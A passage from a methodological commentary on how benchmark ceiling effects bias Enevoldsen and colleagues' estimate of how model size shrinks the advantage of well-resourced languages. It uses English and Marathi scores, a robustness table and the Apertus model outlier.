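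A ceiling could produce that smaller gap. With reasoning, the Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters scored 97.5%, 98.0% and 98.0% in English, but 66.2%, 73.6% and 90.2% in Marathi. The two larger models could therefore beat the smallest by at most 2.5 percentage points in English, compared with 33.8 in Marathi.

Enevoldsen and colleagues analysed log-odds, which have no upper limit, but this doesn't remove the ceiling effect. They marked an answer wrong if the scoring program couldn't find it in the required format. If this happened to 2% of otherwise correct answers, measured accuracy couldn't exceed 98%. Models with true log-odds of 3 and 5 would then appear to have log-odds of about 2.6 and 3.6, which is about half the true difference.

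About a quarter of the combinations of model and language had an accuracy above 90%. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with only some of the models or scores. The table shows how much the advantage of a well-resourced language shrank as model size increased, with both measured in standard deviations:

| Data kept | Models | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 46 | −0.265 |
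| Scores of 90% or less | 45 | −0.245 |
| Models below 95% in English | 29 | −0.205 |
| Models below 90% in English | 20 | −0.188 |

Enevoldsen and colleagues conclude that the ceiling accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the original estimate of the interaction between size and language. This figure does not apply to the overall benefit of size. They give less weight to the analysis that removed individual high scores, because selecting data by the outcome being studied biases the result.

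The check is useful, but only three of the 20 remaining models have more than 10 billion parameters, though the group ranges from 0.5 to 70 billion. One of the three, Apertus 70B, got 22.7% in English and averaged 58.5% in the other languages. The difference was much smaller for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, which got 25.2% in English and averaged 30.8% in the others. A large model that does unusually badly in English makes size appear to reduce the advantage of well-resourced languages, so Apertus may account for part of the effect that remained. Repeating the analysis without the Apertus models would show how much.

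The restriction also removed most of the strong reasoning models. Of the 11 models in the full data that ran both with and without reasoning, only three were left. Enevoldsen and colleagues therefore don't interpret the effects of reasoning in the smaller group.

A study of coherence and scale could use the same check, but to avoid regression to the mean, it would need to choose which models to leave out using their scores on a separate set of questions. The result would apply only to the remaining models, and comparing the strongest models would still require harder questions.
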